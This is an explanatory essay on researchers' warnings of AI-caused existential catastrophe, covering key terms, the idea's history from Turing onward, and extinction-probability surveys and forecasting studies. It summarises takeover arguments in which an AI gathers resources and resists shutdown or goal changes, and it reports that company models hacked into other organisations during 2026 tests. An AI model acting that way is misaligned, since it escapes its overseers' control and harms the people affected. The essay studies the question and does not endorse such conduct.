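# Why AI researchers warn of catastrophe and call for early regulation

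## What the pessimists claim, and when they began to claim it

In September 2026, several people who build advanced AI said publicly that it could kill everyone. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" this. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported both statements in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, along with the critics' usual reply that such warnings are hype meant to raise company valuations and invite regulation that suits incumbents.

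The pessimists hold that AI far more capable than people could escape human control and cause human extinction, or leave humanity permanently without power over its own future. Mathematicians voiced this belief in the 1950s, long before today's AI companies existed. Philosophers and members of online forums developed it between about 1990 and 2014, and since 2023 some of the most eminent scientists in the field have shared it. Other equally eminent scientists think it is close to nonsense. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, found no consensus on how likely the feared scenarios are and no widely accepted estimate of how soon any of them might happen.

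### Five claims in one word

The word "doom" covers at least five claims:

- AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent disempowerment.
- Such a catastrophe is fairly likely.
- It may come soon, within years or a few decades.
- Nobody has an adequate plan to prevent it.
- Governments should act now.

People accept some of these claims and reject others. Hubinger's post contained four of them: AI could kill all humans, the chance of this is above 10%, that chance applies to the next ten years, and Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger did not ask governments to do anything. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied a few hours later, in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reprints. Wolfe did not know what probability to put on "literal extinction", but found the current pace "frankly terrifying" and thought humanity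 would need luck to steer between the various bad outcomes.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but that people should build them anyway, a position that would be unfamiliar to almost everyone in the 2026 debate. He argued that a deadly virus or an asteroid will arrive sooner or later, and that a bigger, more competent culture has a better chance of surviving it. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser, writing under the username lukeprog, included the passage in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012).

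Moravec's case shows that the danger alone does not settle what to do about it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, and the date at 2070, may still want rules now if rules take decades to negotiate, while someone who puts the chance at 50% may oppose every proposed rule because they expect each one to give a less careful developer the lead. Evidence can also bear on one question more than another. An AI agent breaking out of a test environment is some evidence of how hard such systems are to control, but rather little evidence of whether they will end humanity.

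### The terms and the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave the standard definition of *existential risk* in *Existential Risks*: a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is the event itself, either human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The harm must be permanent, so Bostrom classed even a world war with conventional weapons as "endurable" because humanity could recover from it. But if people lived on under machines that they could never again overrule, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody had died. Bostrom also counted a risk as real if people at the time could not rule it out. Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have,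 but by Bostrom's definition they still took an existential risk.

A person's *p(doom)* is the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Veiga reports that Coxon's is a 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. Many p(doom) figures lack a deadline, an exact event, or both.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. As an example of misalignment, the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a bottle factory that is programmed for maximum output and bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A program that outdid the best mathematicians, engineers, negotiators and generals at their own work would qualify, but a program that can only play chess would not, even if it beat every grandmaster. *Recursive self-improvement*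 is AI doing the research that makes the next AI more capable. For instance, a model might find a better way to train models, and a model trained that way might find an even better one.

Two more terms, both from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), concern goals. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might aim only to maximise the number of paperclips. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a machine could have a great deal of it without any concern for people. Bostrom claimed only that such minds are possible in principle, so nobody can infer from the thesis which goals a real system will have. The *instrumental convergence* thesis is that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means. For example, a machine that computes digits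 of pi and a machine that makes paperclips will both achieve less if somebody switches them off, so both have a reason to prevent it. Bostrom credited the underlying idea to two 2008 papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Bostrom added that an agent also has a reason to stop people from altering its goals, since it is unlikely to achieve its present aims if it no longer has them.

The pessimists' basic argument is that companies are trying to build AI far more capable than people and may succeed, but nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system has the goals its makers intend. A system with other goals would probably find it useful to gain resources and to keep people from switching it off. If it were also better than people at planning, persuasion and technology, people could fail to stop it and never get a second chance.

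Recursive self-improvement would make this argument more pressing, because it would leave less time to notice and correct a mistake, but the argument does not strictly depend on it. The argument also does not cover every route to catastrophe. Veiga distinguishes AI that escapes control from AI used by a rogue state or criminals, who might create and spread a disease that kills most of the world's population. Alignment in the narrow sense would not prevent such misuse, because the AI would be doing what its users intended.

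### Pessimists, sceptics and "doomers"

Pessimists are the researchers who think the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is high enough to govern policy, which often means 10% or more. Sceptics think the chance is negligible, unknowable or wrongly conceived. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", as quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). Aidan Gomez, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, complained of "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning" in an interview for O'Brien's *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (2023). (Hinton, whose warnings had prompted the article, was an investor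 in Gomez's company.) Other sceptics argue from history. *Existential risk I don't get it*, a letter on the education site DeepLearning.AI, compares the fear of AI to past alarms that elevators caused brain fever and recorded sound harmed babies. The writer still felt obliged to keep an open mind, out of respect for some of the people who were worried.

Researchers who work mainly on present harms, such as bias, surveillance and lost jobs, are often counted among the sceptics, but many of them are objecting to which harms get attention first. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told O'Brien that Hinton was "skipping over" discrimination, hate language and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". This objection could be sound even if the extinction risk were real. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) takes a similar view, accepting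 that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but arguing that more urgent harms should come first, especially while research money is short.

One person can also hold both concerns. Bengio had warned for years about automated weapons, disrupted job markets and biased data. In a 2023 interview, he said that the short-term and long-term dangers were both very serious. He called himself an optimist compared with Hinton, but still wanted governments to take up the matter.

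Journalists and opponents often call the pessimists "doomers", and a few pessimists call themselves that. *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (Kaste, 2025), a report for American public radio, applies the word to people who want to "hit the brakes" on AI. The explainer *What is an "AI doomer"?* gives three meanings. A doomer may think extinction plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it, as many researchers and heads of AI companies do. A doomer may think extinction highly probable but still worth resisting, as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California do. Or a doomer may be a fatalist who sees no point in trying. People use the word that way about climate change, but such fatalism is uncommon in the AI debate.

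The main problem with the label is this range of meanings. A critic can refute fatalists and appear to have also answered researchers who are looking for a remedy. The word also implies that everyone who fears extinction wants to halt AI development. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a forum post written largely for people inside the debate, recommends longer descriptions such as "people who assign 80+% to Doom". It regards their inconvenience as healthy because it discourages discussing people instead of arguments. As short alternatives, it offers "AI Pessimist" for people who think bad outcomes are quite likely, and "AI concerned" for people who think outcomes could be bad enough to worry about. Neither term has replaced "doomer", and people who use the word cite this as a reason to keep it.

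### From Turing to 2026

Lukeprog's timeline begins with the writer Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy" over the world and proposed destroying them all. Among scientists, the idea starts with Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computing. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) said that thinking machines would probably not take long to outstrip our powers, and that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control".

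Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained how people might lose control of machines. Wiener's evidence was a checkers program that learned from the record of its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed it. If armies let such a machine decide when to launch their missiles, it would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably leave nobody alive. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Its speed would add to the danger, since people might understand its plan only after it had carried the plan out. Wiener wrote that they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". This became known as the alignment problem decades later.

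The idea of recursive self-improvement came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that a good enough machine could design a better one and set off an "explosion", which might end in Utopia or in "the extermination of the human race". Good (1962) suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at greater expense, one with that of a baby, and then one with that of a baby Newton. Its builders would teach this last machine how it is made and ask it for a larger and cheaper design.

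Good's best-known paper, published in 1965, named the process the "intelligence explosion". Later writers tend to leave out its opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good was writing during the Cold War and hoped that such a machine would rescue humanity from its other troubles, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. The filmmaker James Barrat later found a biographical note that Good had written in 1998, aged 82. Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good had come to suspect that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

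The idea found its first real community online. The extropians, a group of technological optimists, started a mailing list in 1991, and according to lukeprog many of the arguments that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later published first took shape there. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, in 2000 and spent the decade arguing the case on mailing lists and blogs, and from 2009 on the forum LessWrong. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's intelligence explosion and gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk that it leads to catastrophe. Yudkowsky often argued that people project human motives onto minds that need not have them. Old magazine covers, for example, showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would be attracted to the same things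 as a human.

Academic philosophers took longer. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom tentatively ranked a "badly programmed superintelligence" only fourth among the sudden ways intelligent life might end, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down. Bostrom's book on the subject, *Superintelligence* (2014), put a fairly sizeable chance on human-level machine intelligence by mid-century, with superintelligence perhaps soon after, and brought the argument to far more readers.

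The warnings became public in 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and Hinton and Bengio both said they were worried. In September 2025, Michigan Public (2025) featured Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky and said that time was running out. The wave of warnings in September 2026 followed a summer in which Anthropic and OpenAI admitted that their models had hacked into other organisations during tests.

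So the concern arose when machines could still do little. The checkers programs Wiener wrote about still played the endgame badly. In a 1970 passage that lukeprog quotes, Good defended raising the issue early. He argued that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous that people should thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980, and that somebody should start an association to do so. Except for Butler, these early writers mostly wanted thought and research rather than laws, though Moravec wanted faster progress. Calls for binding rules became common only in 2023, still before any system could do what the callers feared.

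That gap has since narrowed, though nobody can say by how much. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts helped guide, found early signs of some of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but at levels too low to enable a loss of control. Veiga quotes the report as calling the risk's likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous". The report appeared in February, five months before the companies disclosed the break-ins.

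## How many researchers expect catastrophe, and what their probabilities mean

The typical AI researcher who answers a survey puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at about 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more, depending on how the question is worded. But few researchers name extinction as their biggest worry about AI, people with strong forecasting records give much lower probabilities, and some critics think the numbers are meaningless.

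### The AI Impacts surveys

Most of the evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project under Katja Grace that surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the results of the latest round. Its subtitle sums up the respondents' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". They answered in 2024, before the break-ins of summer 2026.

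The 2023 round was larger. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could find from six leading conferences and journals and paid respondents $50 each. According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 18,459 of the addresses worked and 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15%.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists three questions about extinction, and each respondent got one at random. In the general version, respondents estimated how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. Another version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third kept the general wording but added "within the next 100 years".

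Everyone also got a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to suppose that such machines exist and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question in the 2023 survey | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
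| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 68% of the researchers they surveyed thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. About half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. A researcher can expect AI to go well and still think it has a one in twenty chance of ending in disaster.

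*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey in 2016, reports the same 5% median for an extremely bad outcome, as does the 2022 survey. But the median probability of an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2023, while that of an "on balance bad" outcome rose from 10% to 15%. The 2016 sample was much smaller, at 352 people from two conferences, so some of the change may come from differences in who answered.

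One of the pessimists' best-known arguments is Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. Half of the 2016 respondents thought this argument unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it likely. So the 5% does not depend on most researchers accepting it.

### How the wording changes the answer

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. But the respondents asked about loss of control gave higher probabilities.

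Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts had assigned people at random, and chance alone would rarely produce a three-point gap in the means with groups of this size. The most likely explanation, familiar from psychology, is that people find an event more probable when the question supplies a cause, because the cause helps them imagine it. The doubling of the median somewhat exaggerates the effect. People like round numbers, and when many of them answer 5%, the median can jump from 5% to 10% even if relatively few change their answer.

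The 100-year limit made little difference. Either respondents think nearly all the risk falls within this century, or they pay little attention to dates. The five-outcome question lowered the mean to 9%, perhaps because people had to assign probability to four other futures before the worst one. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) notes that a separate survey, published by Baobao Zhang and colleagues in 2022, found a median of only 2% with similar wording.

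Nobody knows exactly what respondents had in mind. AI Impacts chose the phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to cover futures in which people survive but have lost everything that matters. Some respondents mentioned such futures in their comments, and AI Impacts thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability. The survey therefore doesn't support headlines saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI killing everyone.

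The format of the answer can matter far more than any of this. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) showed one group of people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than those given in the usual format. If researchers behave the same way, their 5% might mean something closer to "very unlikely, but I won't rule it out".

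AI Impacts doubts this. Someone who meant one in a million and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many other respondents wrote 10%, 20% or 50%, and it would be odd if they also meant tiny numbers. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures than those who had not, though more thought would probably correct a slip with percentages. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. The reply is convincing about the people who said 50%, but less so about those who said 5%, whose answers set the median.

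### How a 5% median can go with a 16% mean

Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. The median is 5%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. The mean is 16.3%, because the two most worried people account for 120 of the 163 points. Four of the ten say 10% or more. In this invented example, the median, the mean and the share answering 10% or more are close to the real figures for the general question.

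If the two people at 5% had said 10% instead, the median would double to 10%, and six of the ten people would be at 10% or more. The mean would rise slightly, to 17.3%. If the person at 70% had said 5% and no one else had changed their answer, the mean would fall to 9.8% and the median would stay at 5%. Campaigners who want a large number can truthfully quote the mean, while people who want a small one can just as truthfully quote the median.

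The popular claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction seems to come from the 2022 survey round, in which 48% gave 10% or more to an "extremely bad" outcome. That is just under half, so it is compatible with the median of 5%. If exactly half had said 10% or more, the median would be midway between the two middle answers, and it could be 5% only if those were 0% and 10%. That cannot happen in a survey of hundreds, many of whom say 1% or 5%. In 2023 slightly more than half did say 10% or more, but they were answering the loss-of-control question, which had a median of 10%, and not the question with the 5% median.

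None of these summaries shows how widely the researchers disagree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 1,321 answers to the general question and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. With answers this far apart, the field has no shared view that a single figure could report.

### Who answers, and who writes the questions

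The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, objected that many of the 2023 survey's questions were written from the pessimists' point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Respondents had to assume for some questions that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every AI researcher accepts. Dietterich thought that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

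This criticism is fair for the question with five outcomes, which assumes that such machines exist. A researcher who thinks they are impossible could still answer that they would be dangerous if they existed, and a careless reader would count that as a prediction. The general extinction question makes no such assumption, so someone who thinks the machines will never come can answer 0%. Both questions have a median of 5%, so the assumption cannot fully explain the estimates.

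Respondents may also differ from the 85% who ignored the invitation. Commenting on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a hypothetical case in which worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the rest. In that case, if worried researchers made up 40% of respondents, they would make up only about 18% of all the researchers invited.

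AI Impacts thinks that kind of bias is unlikely. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey, which means few could have quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little", and so would have had no cause to promote, also gave a median of 5%.

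That largely rules out an organized effort by enthusiasts to skew the results, but it does not show what the majority who didn't respond think. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who were declining the survey to say why, and only 12 did. Two of them said they wanted to avoid the consequences they expected from such research, such as attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones.

A survey's results can depend more on who is invited than on who replies. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a later posting of their paper. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave an average probability of 24% to an "extremely bad" outcome, compared with 8% among the most-cited AI authors. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the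 audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, on a question close to the one that had produced 16.2% among researchers. People who choose to attend such an event are probably not representative of other groups.

### Worries, concepts and regulation

An open question gives a very different impression. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from a summer 2024 survey that included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%).

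O'Donovan and colleagues, who work on the social study of science at University College London, object to the AI Impacts approach. They argue that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, and leaves no room for people who would describe the danger in other terms. They take the 3% as a sign that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology.

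The figure is a useful corrective, but it does not contradict the 5% median. A researcher who thinks AI has a one in twenty chance of ending humanity, and is certain to flood elections with lies, may well name the lies as their worry. No worry dominated the answers, and the most common one was mentioned only about three times as often as existential risk. A further 4% named alignment and control, which many pessimists would regard as the same worry as existential risk, and 1% named disempowerment.

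The two teams also disagree over response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for their survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Each figure is right by a different measure. O'Donovan's team sent 99,516 invitations, and 7,595 people began the survey (7.6%), but only 4,260 responses entered the analysis (4.3%). By the stricter measure, the AI Impacts survey's response rate was about three times as high.

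Field (2025) investigated the reasons for this disagreement in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

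The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and wanted more caution. Of the whole sample, 77% or 78% (the paper reports both figures) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% thought such risks overstated, at least a fifth of the sample must have held both opinions. Agreeing that researchers should be concerned is therefore weak evidence that someone expects catastrophe.

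Field also found that many experts did not know the terms pessimists use. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The paper elsewhere describes the 21%, too loosely, as those who had heard of the term. The less familiar people were with it, the more they tended to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some are sceptical because they haven't read the arguments.

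That may be true, but the evidence for it is thin. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry could just as well lead people to read about alignment as the other way round. When Field gave the participants a short passage to read, chosen at random from three warnings and one ordinary news article, their opinions hardly changed. One short passage is a limited test, but the result gives little support to pessimists who believe that sceptics simply haven't heard the argument yet.

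Surveys have asked less often about regulation. In 2024 the Pew Research Center polled 1,013 American AI experts, and 56% worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much, as did 58% of the general public. O'Donovan and colleagues found that two-thirds of the researchers they surveyed would hold the people who create AI systems responsible for the effects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who revised their judgements over three rounds in late 2025. They assigned most responsibility for dealing with AI's risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They also judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause "catastrophic outcomes". Since the leading risks included false information and the centralisation of power, "catastrophic" there probably covers much more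 than human extinction.

Support for slowing AI down may have grown. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 35% of respondents said slower progress than at present over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The surveys used different respondents and questions, so the size of the change is uncertain. Support for more regulation is also weak evidence of researchers' views on extinction, because most of the people in these polls could be thinking about other harms, such as deepfakes.

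### Experts against superforecasters

Being able to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to compare AI experts with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political and economic events a few months or years ahead. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters. Participants first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, and could win prizes for both accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

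The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.1%. The two groups argued for months and could read each other's reasons, but their estimates remained nearly as far apart as before.

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters has at least two ordinary explanations. People who fear AI are more likely to become experts in its dangers, so the experts may have been worried before they knew much. In politics, most dramatic things do not happen, so superforecasters do well to give them low probabilities, and they may have applied the same habit to a technology they did not follow closely.

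In spring 2023 the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, an exercise that brought together people chosen because they disagreed. Over eight weeks, 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts were asked to find the source of their disagreement. The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

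*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, reports that neither misunderstanding nor a lack of effort explained much of the gap. Both groups thought that very powerful AI would probably arrive this century, and their forecasts for the years up to 2030 were fairly similar. The participants looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would show that an AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

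The disagreement came from the two sides' starting assumptions. Sceptics pointed out that humanity has survived a great deal, and wanted very strong evidence before believing that it would not survive this time. They also expected change to be slow enough for people to respond. Concerned participants assumed that a new and more capable kind of agent is dangerous until somebody shows otherwise. The two sides were much closer in their forecasts for the next thousand years. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and concerned participants 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population, or widespread misery. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, which matters a lot for regulation because a danger several centuries away would leave ample time to prepare.

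By 2025 some of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The institute found that the experts and the superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and that both had badly underestimated AI progress. One question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The median superforecaster predicted 2035 and the median expert 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%.

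The experts, who were the more worried group, were less wrong about AI progress, but that does not show that they are right about catastrophe. A person can be wrong about the speed of AI and right that it will not kill us, and the institute found no clear relation between accuracy on the short-term questions and belief in the long-term danger. The forecasting errors do undermine the sceptics' expectation of slow change, which was one of their reasons for a low figure. The superforecasters seem to have adjusted since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, reports forecasts of when AI will beat nearly all professionals at every mainly non-physical job, assuming that it does so this century. The median superforecaster said 2047, three years earlier than the median expert.

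### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Individuals' published p(doom) figures vary even more than the survey answers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, Yudkowsky above 95%, Bengio at 20%, Hinton at 10–20% and LeCun below 0.01%. Some of this variation comes from differing definitions. The list's 46% for Christiano, for example, comes from a 2023 post and is the probability that humanity will have "irreversibly messed up" its future, in any way, within ten years of building powerful AI. Christiano put the probability that most humans would die in that period at 20%. In the same post, Christiano admitted to giving different numbers on different days, perhaps 50% on one and 33% on another, without having learned anything in between.

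Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should not use such figures. They considered the ways a probability could be justified and found none that works for AI.

Past frequencies can justify a probability. An insurer that knows how often drivers of a certain age crash can estimate the next driver's risk. But we have no record of any species building machines more capable than itself. We can compare AI to other cases, such as the extinction of other animals or the effects of earlier technologies, but each comparison gives a different answer, and we have no basis for choosing among them.

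A causal model can support a probability estimate when there are no past cases to count. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers can count asteroids, calculate their orbits and work out the energy of an impact. There is no comparable theory for AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reached his well-known estimate by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, but each of those probabilities is a judgement.

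The remaining reason we might trust someone's judgement about AI is that their earlier judgements turned out well, as we do with superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such a record shows little about rare events. Two forecasters might each assess 100 unrelated disasters, each of which really has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. One says 0.1% every time and the other says 1%. There is about a 90% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case both forecasters look excellent, although the second has overstated the danger tenfold. Their scores under the usual scoring rules would barely differ. We would need thousands of such questions to tell the forecasters apart, and nobody has them.

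The psychologist Steven Pinker went further in November 2026 and argued that such probabilities express moods. Christiano's changeable numbers fit that description fairly well. Field's clusters do not, because people's level of concern was tied to specific beliefs about whether AI will have goals and whether we can switch it off. These beliefs could be wrong, but they are about machines and could change with evidence. A probability based on them is a rough summary of an opinion, even if the exact number is unreliable.

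Answers can also agree closely without anyone having estimated the risk. Kauk asked 241 language models the general AI Impacts question, and their answers were much closer together than the researchers' had been, with a median of 10% and nine-tenths of them between 3.5% and 15.8%. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The answers were probably something like an average of what people had written about p(doom) in the models' training data.

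Reports of forecasts can also misstate what a number measures. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of a panel that forecasts AI progress, at first presented 23% as the probability of a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. The institute had actually asked the experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that this scenario best matched reality. It corrected the text after a reader pointed out the error.

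AI Impacts offers two replies to people who would discard the numbers. The first is that even poor guesses can refute a false belief. The surveys show that some people who work in AI take extinction seriously, and they would show this even if every figure in them were badly calibrated. People used to say that nobody in the field did, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. This reply seems right, but it only supports investigating the danger. AI Impacts asks for no more than that, and calls the figures rough estimates that people should not act on directly.

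The other reply is that a government cannot avoid guessing how large the danger is. It guesses that the danger is small if it lets companies build whatever they like, and that the danger is large enough to justify restrictions if it imposes them. If it refuses to name a probability, it is still guessing, but it hides the guess from criticism.

The importance of the exact figure depends on the cost of the rule. Suppose a rule would remove a tenth of the risk, and society regards its cost as equal to a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing everything. The rule is then worth having if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.01%. The superforecasters, the sceptics of the adversarial collaboration and the concerned experts would all support it, even though their estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, but LeCun would not. If the rule were 500 times as costly, the threshold would rise to 5%. Only the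 concerned experts would then support it, and the decision would depend on whose p(doom) is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably object that "a tenth of the risk" is one more invented number. They advised governments to prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, and a rule of the kind just described is such a policy because it imposes little burden. Justifying a burdensome policy, such as a long halt to AI development, requires defending a particular range of probabilities. That defense has to draw on the arguments that led researchers to their numbers, because a survey median is not enough.

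## How individual researchers came to the view

The best-known pessimists reached their estimates of the risk in different ways. Some were persuaded by an abstract argument when computers could still do very little. Others built AI for decades without much worry, until language models surprised them. A few worried early and decided they should build the technology themselves. Since 2024, several employees of the leading companies have resigned over what they saw there or what they expected to see next.

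These experiences are evidence about different things. A researcher who sees a chatbot reason better than they thought possible learns that powerful AI may be close, but not much about what such an AI would do.

### Argument before capable systems existed

Eliezer Yudkowsky at first wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. As a teenager in the 1990s, he wrote essays urging its development, and he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build it. He was convinced that this posed no danger. He reasoned that if some things really are right and others wrong, a mind far smarter than ours would find out which and act accordingly, and that if nothing is right or wrong, nobody has anything to lose.

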